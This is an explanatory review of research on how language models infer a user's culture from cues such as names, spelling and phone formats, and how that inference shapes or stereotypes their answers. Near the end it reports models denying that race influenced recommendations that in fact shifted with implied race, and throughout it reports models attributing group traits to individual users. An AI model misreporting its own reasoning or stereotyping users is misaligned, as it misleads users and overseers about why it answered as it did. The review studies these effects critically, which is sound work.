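# Inferring a User's Cultural Background Without Stereotyping

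## Why does an AI need to know anything about a user's culture?

People all over the world use chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often in English, to ask about recipes, schoolwork, illness and quarrels at home. Few of these questions include everything needed for a good answer. People asking a friend for help leave out whatever the friend already knows, and much of that is cultural, such as which sport "football" means, what counts as a polite refusal, or how much say a father has in his adult daughter's career. An assistant that lacks this context can guess the user's background from hints in the conversation, ask, or give everyone the same answer. Each approach fails some users, and guessing has the particular risk of attributing to a person views that she does not hold.

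*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a request can be incomplete. An ambiguous request has more than one interpretation, so it is unclear which problem the user means to pose. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but lacks a fact needed to solve it, as when a parent asks for the right dose of a medicine without giving the child's weight. The paper argues that underspecification is hard to notice. Competing interpretations tend to show in the wording, but a missing fact leaves no trace, and a model can fill it in silently and answer confidently. Culture blurs this distinction, because an ambiguous question about "football" looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that the word names more than one game.

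### What a request can leave to culture

What a word refers to can depend on the user's culture. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) opens with the question "What color is a football?" In the United States the answer is brown. In Britain a football is the ball that Americans use for soccer, and the usual answer is black and white. The only hint in the question is the spelling, since Americans write "color" and the British write "colour". Such a spelling is a cue, which means anything in a conversation or account that hints at a user's background, such as a name, a place, a shop or a stored memory. A model that relies on spelling will be right about many users and wrong about some. As Jin and colleagues concede, a person can write British English and live in an American culture, and plenty of people who use one spelling or the other belong to neither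 culture. A student in Jakarta who learned American spelling at school may never have seen an American football.

In other cases the user's words are clear, but the answer depends on a cultural convention, a practice that is nearly uniform within a country, like its currency or unit of temperature. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what temperature to set the oven to. "350" is a sensible answer for a cake if the oven shows Fahrenheit, but in Celsius it is hotter than most home ovens go. The paper studies units of measurement because countries standardize them, which they don't do with norms of behaviour. For conventions like these, a correct guess about the user's country nearly determines the answer. But the British mix metric and imperial units, so the paper leaves Britain out of its questions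 on distance and room size.

Suppose a user asks for a polite message turning down a colleague's invitation to dinner. Some people would find "Sorry, I can't make it" perfectly courteous. Others would think it curt and expect a reason, some regret and perhaps a suggestion of another date. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), which sorts incomplete questions into types, includes a type for expressions like "polite", which have a general meaning but a specific interpretation that varies with a person's perspective. Knowing the user's country helps only a little, because the same person may need only five words to turn down an old friend but a paragraph to turn down her manager.

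Cultural values also matter. These are views about how to live that are more common in some societies than in others but vary widely within each. One example is a view about how much weight a grown child should give to a parent's wishes, which can determine what a user is asking for.

### Two readings of one request

A hypothetical user signs as Mei and writes in English: "My father wants me to turn down a job abroad, but I have accepted it. How do I tell him?"

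The family-first reading is that Mei wants help winning her father's consent, even this late, or at least protecting his standing in the family. A useful reply might suggest that she find out what worries him, speak first to a relative he listens to, and make sure he hears the news from her. It might also offer wording that leaves him room to give his blessing. The decision-first reading is that she has made up her mind and wants help telling him. A useful reply would tell her to say so early and plainly, acknowledge his disappointment, and not let the conversation become a negotiation over whether she goes.

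Her message fits both readings. "I have accepted it" favours the decision-first reading, and it deserves real weight because it is the only thing Mei has said about her own position. But a person can sign a contract and still badly want her father's approval. If her choice is settled, a reply about winning consent reopens a question she had closed, and may sound as though the assistant has taken her father's side. But if she hopes for his blessing, a script for announcing a decision could damage the relationship she was trying to protect.

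Her name is the tempting cue, but getting from "Mei" to the family-first reading takes three steps. A model would first have to estimate her culture from her name, which is background inference. "Mei" suggests a Chinese family, but it is also a Japanese given name, and a woman called Mei may have grown up in Chengdu or in Leeds. The model would then need a group generalization, a claim about what is common in a group, such as that Chinese daughters defer to their fathers. That claim may or may not be accurate. Finally, the model would have to apply it to this particular woman, who has already taken the job against her father's wishes.

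Even to do what Mei asks, an assistant may need to know something about her culture. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should aim at, distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what she intends, and reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that nobody wants extreme literalness. The paper adds that grasping a person's intention may require understanding the culture, institutions and practices through which people work out what others imply.

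So even with the modest aim, the assistant needs some knowledge of how cultures differ. If its reply contains an opening sentence for Mei to say to her father, that sentence either invites his agreement or reports a decision. An assistant with no opinion about families still has to write one or the other, unless it writes both or asks her first. To do either of those, it must already know that a daughter in her position might mean two different things. It is less obvious that the assistant needs to know which culture is Mei's.

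### What "culture" covers, and why research falls back on country

Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined the word. They note that people use it for heritage such as music and food, for interactions between people, such as politeness norms, and for the whole way of life that sets a group apart. According to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), the high-level definition that language researchers use most is the artifacts and practices that a social group shares. For answering requests, it is useful to define culture broadly as the shared practices and views that people use to fill the gaps in what others say.

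The group need not be a nation. Adilazuarda and colleagues place every individual at the intersection of several cultures, including political, professional, religious, regional and class-based ones, and the situation makes some more prominent than others. Mei might be an engineer, a Methodist and a Londoner, and any of these could be more relevant than her name to how she talks to her father. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) go further, drawing on sociolinguistics to treat culture as the part of the social context that becomes relevant in a given interaction. They argue that people partly create their identities through the way they talk.

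It is hard to build a test set out of that, so researchers mostly use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for culture, which is usually country or language. Papers disagree about which is more common. *Cultural Authenticity* describes country borders as the most popular boundary. In the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues, 37 of 90 papers used a geographical region, 35 a language, and 17 both. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) found that, of more than 375 papers, 72.8% relied mainly on language and 22.2% on a country or region. It also covers translation research, where language is the natural unit, which may explain some of the difference.

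Language and nationality are popular proxies for culture because they are easy to get. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that language is always present in the text, whereas users have to state richer context and often don't. But very different people can send the same health question in Spanish. The paper gives the hypothetical examples of a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in a Mexican village and an Argentine patient, who differ in their clinical norms, resources and beliefs about health. Nationality, combined with existing surveys, lets researchers cover many cultures at once. Zhou and colleagues grant this but object that nations are political units and are not culturally homogeneous. Miao and colleagues, who use country as their proxy, admit that doing so may reinforce the stereotype that people from one country share a single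 culture.

How useful it is to know a user's country depends on the request. Country is a nearly ideal guide for the oven question, since a whole country tends to use one temperature scale. It is a poor guide for Mei's, because people from the same country disagree widely about what children owe their parents, and she hasn't named a country anyway.

### Infer, ask or default

A designer can choose among three policies for requests like these.

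The assistant can infer the user's background from cues and tailor its answer to it without being asked, which Jin and colleagues call implicit personalization. In their account, a model takes a meaning from the user's text and possibly also a background, and implicit personalization occurs when changing only the background changes the answers the model tends to give. It would occur, for example, if Mei's message drew one kind of advice when she signed it "Mei" and another when she signed it "Emma". Several research groups have tested whether models behave this way, and some researchers want them to. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out an ideal of cultural localization, under which a cultural question in Bengali should get an answer faithful to Bengali culture rather than one rooted in American culture, though it concedes that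 language is often a noisy proxy for culture.

Miao and colleagues write down how a model should ideally make the inference:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) · P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, B a possible background and y an answer. The last term, P(B | X), is the background inference, which gives the probability of each background given the conversation. The term before it is the probability of an answer given both the conversation and that background. The model multiplies the two for each background and adds up the results, so it never has to treat its best guess as certain. Suppose the cues make it 70% likely that the user is American and 30% likely that she is French. Then the probability of an answer in Fahrenheit is about 70%, because Americans almost always use Fahrenheit and the French almost always use Celsius.

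In Mei's case, however, even certainty that her family was Chinese would leave P(y | X, B) spread over both readings, because families with the same background differ. X includes what Mei has said about herself. An assistant that ignored X and inferred the answer from her group alone would be stereotyping in the ordinary sense, which means treating a person as having a trait because the group is thought to have it, without regard to evidence about that person.

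Instead of inferring, the assistant can ask a clarifying question before it answers, when the answer depends on something it does not know. It might ask Mei, "Are you hoping he will come round, or do you mainly want to let him know?" She can answer that without mentioning her ethnicity, which would be harder if it asked, "What is your cultural background?" Asking delays the answer, though, and in the oven example, giving both units may be easier.

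Or the assistant can use a neutral default, an answer meant to be the same for every user, whatever the cues suggest. In the football example, Jin and colleagues' default is to say that an American football is brown and a soccer ball is usually black and white. This is also a plural answer, one that gives several readings or options and lets the user choose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a general method for plural answers, in which the model restates an unclear question in up to five precise versions and answers each. A default can also be a single answer. An assistant that always told people in Mei's position to announce the decision plainly would be treating all users alike, though people could dispute whether that is neutral.

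These are deliberate policies, and a system may follow none of them. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out long research tasks and sorts their responses to incomplete queries into three categories: the agent answers without recognizing the gap, recognizes it and states an assumption, or asks. An agent that doesn't recognize the gap may give an answer that looks like a neutral default, but no one has checked that it suits every user. An agent that states its assumption is still inferring, but the user can at least object.

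Under any of these policies, an assistant can make two opposite errors. It can impose a group's view on someone who does not hold it, as when it coaches Mei to win her father's permission although she has already decided. Or it can ignore a background that matters, as when Mei wants his blessing and it gives her a script for breaking with him. Zhou and colleagues describe two corresponding aims for language technology. It should be adaptive, responding differently in different cultural contexts, and discerning, avoiding reductive stereotypes and adaptations that users do not want. These aims often conflict, and the right balance depends on the application. A shopping agent that buys food that breaks the user's religious dietary laws has adapted too little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a recipe app can reasonably offer ingredient substitutions by culture, while a healthcare app may do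 better with what the medical literature calls cultural humility than with adaptations that could stereotype or stigmatize the patient.

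## What can language models infer about a user's culture, and from which cues?

A deployed assistant usually has more information than a single message. The company that runs it may provide the name on the user's account, the app's language and a rough location. The model may also have earlier messages or notes saved from past conversations, and some users say where they are from. The table below lists cues roughly from weakest to most explicit.

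| Cue | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes and topics, such as a favourite dish | A group in which the interest is more common | Whether the user belongs to that group |
| Name | Ancestry, and sometimes gender, age or class | Where she grew up; a surname may come from a marriage |
| Spelling, word choice and dialect | The variety of a language that she learned or grew up with | Where she lives now |
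| Language of the message | The countries and communities that use it | Which of them is hers, and whether it is her second language |
| Location | Local prices, laws and units | Whether she lives there or is on a trip |
| Local details, such as a shop, postcode or phone number format | The country where she lives or shops | How long she has been there, and whether she shares views common there |
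| Earlier conversations and stored memory | Several cues at once | Whether they are still true, and whether they concern her or a friend |
| A statement, such as "I am from Brazil" | A background that she chose to mention | What it means to her, and whether it matters for this question |

A single cue often signals several attributes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) points out that a name conveys race, socioeconomic status and other attributes, so researchers who swap one name for another change more than the user's apparent ethnicity. Users also leave cues without knowing it. Miao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a writer's choice among English synonyms can hint at their native language.

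The choice of cue also affects how much a model's answers change. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same identities to seven models in six ways. They took names from North Carolina's voter register, keeping a name only if 90% of the people who had it shared the attribute in question. They then tested for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task (such as medical or legal advice) and an attribute (age, gender or race). A name in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, produced differences in one combination, real users' earlier conversations in nine, and a direct statement in the user's message in 20. People rarely state their race or age before asking a question, so studies that rely on such statements may overestimate how much models tailor their answers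 in ordinary use.

### What one or two cues reveal

The most direct test of whether models can work out a user's country is CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), a dataset Miao and colleagues built to study units of measurement. It covers Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one conversation, a user contacts customer support about a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the chatbot asks for a name and phone number. The American user is James and gives a number like (302) 555-0182, while the French user is Antoine and gives 06 12 34 56 78. Both then ask what temperature the thermometer shows. The correct unit is Fahrenheit for James and Celsius for Antoine, and the researchers score only the unit.

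The dataset has 4,992 such conversations, each about one of 172 images. In 3,672 of them the user asks about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, where the country determines the unit. The rest concern words for times of day and for quantities, which have no single correct answer. Every conversation comes in six versions:

1. The final question alone, with no conversation before it.
2. A full conversation with neutral wording, such as "an online platform", in place of each cue.
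3. A conversation that stops after one cue, at which point the user asks the question.
4. A conversation that stops after two cues.
5. A full conversation with the same two cues.
6. The neutral conversation with "I am from France", or another country, added.

To check that the cues worked, Miao and colleagues had people answer in the chatbot's place. These participants had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years, and they chose the right unit in 91% of cases. On American conversations that the researchers mixed in as a control, they were right only 75% of the time, so people also find it hard to answer in someone else's units.

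The researchers asked each model which country the user is from and, separately, gave it the user's own question, which calls for a unit. Their formula for an ideal answer weights the answer for each possible background by the probability of that background. The country question tests the background inference, P(B | X), and the user's own question tests the final result, P(y | X). The version in which the user states her country comes closest to testing the remaining term, P(y | X, B), alone.

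Suppose the name Antoine makes France 80% likely, Brazil 15% and the United States 5%. France and Brazil both use Celsius, so the formula gives Celsius a probability of about 95%, even though France is only 80% likely. For most units, a wrong guess about the country is therefore often harmless. A model that applied the formula with accurate conventions for every country should generally get the unit right at least as often as the country.

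The models did the reverse. With no cues, they almost never named the right country but chose the right unit roughly 30% to 60% of the time, because a plausible guess is often correct. One cue raised accuracy on the country to about 80%, and two cues made it almost perfect. Accuracy on the unit rose much more slowly and was still much lower after two cues, even though the prompt told the models to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background.

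Each user's two cues in CAPRI always point to the same country, so it includes nobody with, for example, a Chinese first name and a Leeds postcode. The models were also small or inexpensive, including Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and several open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Their near-perfect accuracy on the country shows that they recognize national phone formats, shops and names when the cues agree, but not that they could infer the background of an emigrant or someone with parents from two countries.

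### Inferring a culture without using it

To answer Antoine well, a model has to infer that he is probably French, recall that the French use Celsius, and use both facts in its reply. Most of the models could make the inference and recall the convention, but they often failed to combine them. When the user stated a country, the gap between the two questions narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2, which seemed unable to connect countries with their units.

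Miao and colleagues tested this by having models reason step by step in writing before answering. This improved the choice of unit, and explicitly telling the models to infer the user's background first improved it more. With that instruction, the best models got the unit right at least as often as the country. This is probably because nothing in the user's question prompts the model to infer nationality. Once the model has written that Zhang Wei is a Chinese name, that text influences the rest of its answer.

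Small models benefited less. The researchers used a keyword search to count how often the written reasoning linked the user's identity to the choice of unit. With the explicit instruction, the smallest Gemma 4 model made this link in 3% of cases and the largest in 93%. The search missed some implicit links, so the low figures probably understate how often those models made the link.

The same disconnect appears when there are no cues. Asked where an unknown user was from, the models most often declined to say. When they named a country, it was usually the United States, and one Qwen model named it 94% of the time. Yet they preferred metric units, which an American user would find unfamiliar. The exception was price, which Gemini gave in dollars every time. The models may favor dollars because English text mentions them so often. A search of a large web corpus found twice as many mentions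 of "USD" as of all the other currencies in the study combined. But text frequency explains the preference for metric units less well, because about 70% of that corpus's mentions of speed were in imperial units.

Models can infer a user's country even more easily from the language of the conversation than from names and shops. In a small trial, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese for the South Korean, French and Brazilian users. One Qwen model then identified the country easily, even when it saw only the final question. It still gave the price in dollars 29% of the time when language was the only cue. The trial also overstates how informative language is, because it counted French as a sign of France and Portuguese as a sign of Brazil, while an assistant may also have French-speaking users in Dakar and Montreal and Portuguese-speaking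 users in Lisbon.

An answer can also change without the model adapting to the user's culture. Miao and colleagues showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked it to choose between words such as "evening" and "night". Adding one cue changed one of its answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. A French cue and an Indian cue had the same effect, so the model seems to have reacted to the presence of a cue rather than its content. In another example, Gemini chose "half" instead of "some" to describe a basket of eggs when a user called Lucas mentioned samba. When he said outright that he was from Brazil, it chose "some" again.

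A model could give Mei different advice because of her name without having inferred that she was Chinese. It could also identify her as probably Chinese when asked, yet not use that guess in its advice. Studies of how names change recommendations measure only the model's answers.

### Reading the model's internal estimate

Asking a model about its user can also mislead because the model may decline to state someone's race or gender and still have an estimate that affects its answers. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) therefore examined models' internal states as well as their replies. It studied 13 groups defined by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. These groups are not cultures, but the American racial categories it used overlap with what a name like Mei might suggest.

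The researchers generated 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a user says hello, with or without stating a group they belong to, and then asks for advice in six more messages. These messages mention foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of a group, like miso soup for Asian users. They drew most of these items from 141 social science articles. In some conversations, the stereotypes clash with the user's stated group, as when a user who says he is a man asks about clothing design.

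To read the internal estimate they used a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers. For each group k it calculates a score:

score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of activations, w_k is the list of weights the probe learned for group k, and b_k is a constant. For each group, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and the constant to get a score. It predicts the group with the highest score. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on greetings such as "Hello, I am an Asian woman", followed by the phrase "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the activations there. They put greetings that revealed nothing into a "no information" class. They could then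 insert the same phrase later in a conversation to see what the probe predicted, without the phrase becoming part of the conversation.

The probes suggested that stereotypical content strongly affected what the models inferred about users who had said nothing about themselves. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. But when the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. When a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture" after a stereotypically Asian conversation, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

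Stating an identity reduced the effect but didn't always remove it. When users said they were white but then mentioned interests stereotypical of another race, the probe for Gemma favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one. All three models had problems with gender, including Llama, which was otherwise good at retaining what users said. Its probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. An assistant with the same weakness might keep treating a user as Chinese because she asked about mooncakes, even after she had explained that she grew up in an English family.

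In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards predicting that the user was a child, which suggests that the probes don't carry over well from short greetings to longer exchanges. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, checked this by training similar probes on stated identities in Llama 3.1 and two newer models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on statements like those in their training data. They scored only about 0.4 on a mix of real chats and adversarial prompts, where the task was to predict what the model itself would answer about its user. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on such conversations scored about 0.7.

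A probe trained on statements like "I am Asian" may therefore partly detect the statement rather than the model's estimate of the user. This casts more doubt on the exact percentages in the 2025 study than on its main finding. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured, without a probe, the probability each model assigned to different group names after "I think the race of this user is", and stereotypes shifted those probabilities too.

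They then tried to correct the problem with the probe's weights. They multiplied the weights for a chosen group by a constant and added the result to the model's activations in ten of its later layers, which pushed the internal estimate towards that group. This worked well when the user had stated an identity. Even after a conversation full of clashing stereotypes, the stated group became the most probable continuation in more than 77% of cases, and in 100% for many groups. When the constant was too large, the replies degraded until the model wrote only the group's name.

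Pushing towards "no information" mostly failed, and replies to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. This result is more relevant to Mei, who has stated no background, because the method could not stop the model from guessing about such users. It could still help a model retain what a user has said about herself.

### Do models respond to the person or the topic?

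A user who mentions miso soup gives a cue about her background, but she also introduces Japanese food as a topic. If a model then recommends a Japanese film, it might have inferred that she is Asian, or it might just be staying on the topic of Japan. Templates that contain many stereotypes make it hard to tell which explanation is correct.

A later study by Neplenbroek and three co-authors, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), examined how models answer high-stakes questions after an earlier conversation. The differences in answers between groups of users were often statistically significant, but small. The models were poor at inferring users' demographics from the conversation, whether the researchers asked them or probed them. The topics that users had discussed explained most of the differences in the answers.

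This does not necessarily contradict CAPRI, where two cues were enough for near-perfect inference. CAPRI tests only for country, and its cues, such as a typical name, a national newspaper or a phone format, are chosen to point to one country. Ordinary chats may contain nothing so specific, and a person's age or race leaves fewer reliable traces than their country does.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, repeated the basic experiment on five models, including the newer Qwen3 and Phi-4. They wrote pairs of conversations from the same outline, one with implicit cues to the user's race, gender or age and one without, and ended each with a request for five films. The cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Cues that the user was Black or a child did so in every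 model, while cues that the user was white did so in none. The models' ordinary recommendations may already have resembled those they gave to users they took to be white, though the experiment didn't test this.

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Yan and colleagues therefore measured how far a cue moved the activations from their state in the matched neutral conversation. Where cues had a strong effect, larger movements went with larger changes in the recommendations. They then removed the direction of that movement while the model was writing. In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction linked to race lowered the share of films that fitted racial stereotypes by 9 to 13 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. On a broader measure of change in the recommendations, removal was up to nine times as effective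 as telling the model to ignore demographics. In Mistral, that instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotypical.

Removing one influence could disturb others. In Qwen3-8B, removing the influence of race also reduced the effect of age, which may be undesirable when the cues suggest that the user is a child. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a model's estimate of who the user is from its response to what the user talked about. For example, Mei's conversation about a disapproving father might lead a model towards advice about family duty even if she signed it "Emma".

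The studies that look inside models all use open ones with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of those commercial systems, so only their developers can currently check whether they form firmer estimates of their users or whether those estimates influence their answers less.

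## How do answers change when a model presumes a culture?

A tester can find out whether a model treats users differently by sending it two versions of the same message and comparing the answers, without access to the model's activations. For example, she could send Mei's question a few hundred times signed "Mei" and a few hundred times signed "Emma", then count how often the reply is about winning the father's consent and how often it is about telling him. If nothing else changed, a consistent difference must come from the name. The tester still wouldn't know whether the model had presumed a culture, because the names may differ in ways other than culture. She also wouldn't know whether the change would help the woman who asked.

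### A causal test

Jin and colleagues treat this as a problem of cause and effect. They write the condition for implicit personalization, that changing only the inferred background B changes the answers, as:

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

Here Y is the model's answer, and b₀ and b₁ are two backgrounds, such as American and British. The term "do" means that the experimenter sets the background instead of observing it. This matters because real British and American users ask about different things, so comparing the answers they get would mix the effect of their backgrounds with the effect of their questions.

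The most direct experiment would be to change the model's internal estimate of the user's culture from American to British and leave everything else alone. Jin and colleagues ruled this out because nobody could locate that estimate inside a large model. Later work by Yan and colleagues gets closer in small open models, but it can't fully separate the estimate from the model's response to the topic.

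Jin and colleagues therefore change the background from outside, a method they call indirect intervention:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British English.
2. Take a question written in the style of one.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the other without changing its meaning.
4. Collect the model's answer to each version.
5. Repeat with many questions.

The method assumes that both versions mean the same thing. If they do, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the inferred background. Jin and colleagues concede that rewriting may sometimes change the meaning.

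Numerical answers are easy to compare by subtraction. For free text, the researchers give each pair of answers a similarity score between 0 and 1 and choose a threshold. They then use a sign test to check whether more than half of the pairs fall below the threshold, by a margin too large to be chance. Suppose 65 of 100 pairs score below it. If each pair were equally likely to land on either side, 65 or more would score below it only about 0.2% of the time, so the tester would conclude that the paired answers tend to be less similar than the threshold.

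Their cultural case uses 1,650 questions whose answers differ between Britain and America. Half are factual, like the football question, and half ask for opinions, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The researchers collected 203 pairs of words like "metro" and "tube", had GPT-4 add one word from a pair to each question, and then replaced it with the other. They tested GPT-4 and six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Alpaca families. The average similarity between paired answers was 0.83 to 0.85, and all seven models passed the test for implicit personalization on both kinds of question.

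The size of this effect is hard to judge. A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the threshold has to allow for ordinary variation, but the paper doesn't give the threshold's value. It also describes GPT-4's effect as the strongest, although GPT-4's paired answers were as similar to each other as any other model's.

Jin and colleagues present this as a case where personalization benefits the user, which is plausible for a question about footballs. But a similarity score shows only that two answers differ, so the study's design can't determine what kind of difference it found. The model could have given the American answer to the British wording. The opinion questions are more troubling. If the spelling "colour" makes a model more likely to give a typically British view of alcohol, the model is inferring the user's values from her spelling.

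Many experiments can show neither useful adaptation nor stereotyping. An experiment can only show that adaptation is useful if it has a standard for the right answer, such as the correct unit in Miao and colleagues' CAPRI dataset or the users' own judgement. Showing stereotyping requires evidence that the model attributed a group's trait to someone who had given no sign of having it.

A second test by Jin and colleagues has a clearer standard because it measures the quality of the answer, and a worse essay for a second-language speaker would not be a useful adaptation. They took 518 essay questions from English-language exams and had GPT-4 rewrite them, once in African American English and once with errors typical of people who speak English as a second language. The models then wrote essays, which an automatic scorer graded. Jin and colleagues conclude that only Alpaca treated the groups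 differently. But five of the other six models also had at least one difference that met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

The rewriting may explain some of those differences. One original question includes an instruction to "use specific reasons" in the answer, while the African American English version includes only a question about why the student thinks so. A model could write a less detailed essay for the second version without inferring anything about the student.

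### What a name adds

Names matter in practice because assistants often know the user's name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that OpenAI found the user's name was the most common memory ChatGPT stored. They measured how a name changes the answers to requests for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. They took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, 900 in all, and put each name in the instructions before the question. They also asked the same questions without a name.

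The second condition is essential, because models mention some cultures even when they know nothing about the user. Pawar and colleagues therefore calculated:

effect of the name = share of answers tailored to the country when the prompt includes a name from that country − share tailored to it when the prompt has no name

A larger language model judged whether each answer was tailored to a particular country. An answer that listed dishes from around the world didn't count as tailored. On 300 answers that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 95% of the time. The effect of adding a name was the change in the percentage of tailored answers. For example, if 10% of answers were tailored to Japan without a name and 35% with a Japanese name, the effect would be 25 percentage points.

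Four open models produced about 360,000 answers. When the models had no name for the user, their answers drew most often on Japanese and Indian culture. Adding a name had very uneven effects. In Llama 3.1, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers tailored to those countries by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Indian names also had a strong effect across the models. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names sometimes made answers less tailored to those countries than they were with no name. A smaller test of GPT-4o-mini found strong effects for Japanese, Korean, Indian and Turkish names.

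Pawar and colleagues suggest that this unevenness may reflect how much text from each country is online. A model may have been trained on plenty of text linking Korean names with Korean food, and less linking Filipino names with Filipino food. Results also varied by name, with most names leading to relatively few tailored answers and a small number leading to many.

Questions containing the word "tradition" rarely led to culturally specific answers when the model wasn't given a name, but they often did when it was. The average score for clothing questions rose more than for any other topic, from 0.071 without a name to 0.121 with one. These averages cover all 30 countries and are far smaller than the Korean and Russian figures.

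Some names occur in several countries, and the models tended to favour one country over the others. "James" scored 12.2% for the United States and 5.5% for the United Kingdom, but only 0.6% for Canada. "Carlos" scored 13.3% for Mexico and 1.2% for Portugal. The gap was smaller for "Yu", which can be Chinese or Japanese and scored 15.2% for Japan and 13.7% for China. A Portuguese user called Carlos who asks what to wear to a wedding is therefore more likely to get Mexican suggestions than Portuguese ones.

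For Carlos, that is simply a wrong guess about his country. For most of the other results, the study can't be used to separate useful adaptation from stereotyping, because it has names but no users. If a woman called Ji-woo asks for a dinner recipe, she may be glad to get a Korean one if she lives in Seoul and can buy the ingredients locally, but if she grew up in Copenhagen, she may find it odd that the assistant never suggests anything else. The questions also invite culturally specific answers, so the results don't show how a name would affect advice about a father and a job.

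### Stated and unstated identity

A user who states her background may be asking the assistant to consider it. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested whether models treat a stated background differently from one the user reveals without stating it. They studied four American racial groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two requests, one for universities to consider and one for neighbourhoods to live in.

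The study revealed a user's race in three ways. Some users stated it, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others mentioned something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The rest wrote in a dialect associated with their group. The study sent about 120,000 requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. It varied details such as budgets and test scores so that these would not explain the differences between groups.

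Official American statistics then provided a measure of the recommendations:

mean share = (1/|R|) × Σ (members of the user's group in r ÷ all people in r)

One way to measure whether a model's recommendations lean towards a group is to average that group's share of residents across the recommended places. If a model recommends three neighbourhoods to a Black user, and 60%, 30% and 15% of their residents are Black, the mean share is 35%. This doesn't measure whether the user would like living there.

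Stating a race had the largest effect for every group except white users, whose recommendations stayed close to those for users who revealed nothing. Associations had a smaller but consistently significant effect. The effect of dialect was occasionally significant but minimal. In one example, mentioning the volunteering was enough for a model to recommend historically Black colleges to a student who had not mentioned race.

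The models generated the initial lists of associations and dialect features, and the researchers filtered them. This makes the experiment a good test of whether models act on their own associations, but it may overstate the effect of what real users happen to mention.

The explanations given with the recommendations are better evidence of stereotyping than the shares are. Even when users differed only in dialect and all raised the same concern about cost, the models were more likely to mention lenient admissions standards to Hispanic users and part-time work to Black users. When users stated their race, the models mentioned science and engineering more often to Asian students and agriculture more often to Black students. Nothing in those requests suggested such preferences, so the models were attributing them based on the group.

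Users who said "keep in mind" had at least asked for tailoring, but it was often narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained 7.8% of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago combined, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained more than half. A user who states her race for the model to consider may still want to hear about more than a few famous districts.

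Kantharuban and colleagues then had each user ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. The models nearly always answered yes when Black users had stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time when users of any group had only implied it. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users and to users who revealed no identity.

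| Model | Model said race played a part | Model did not say so | User revealed no identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |

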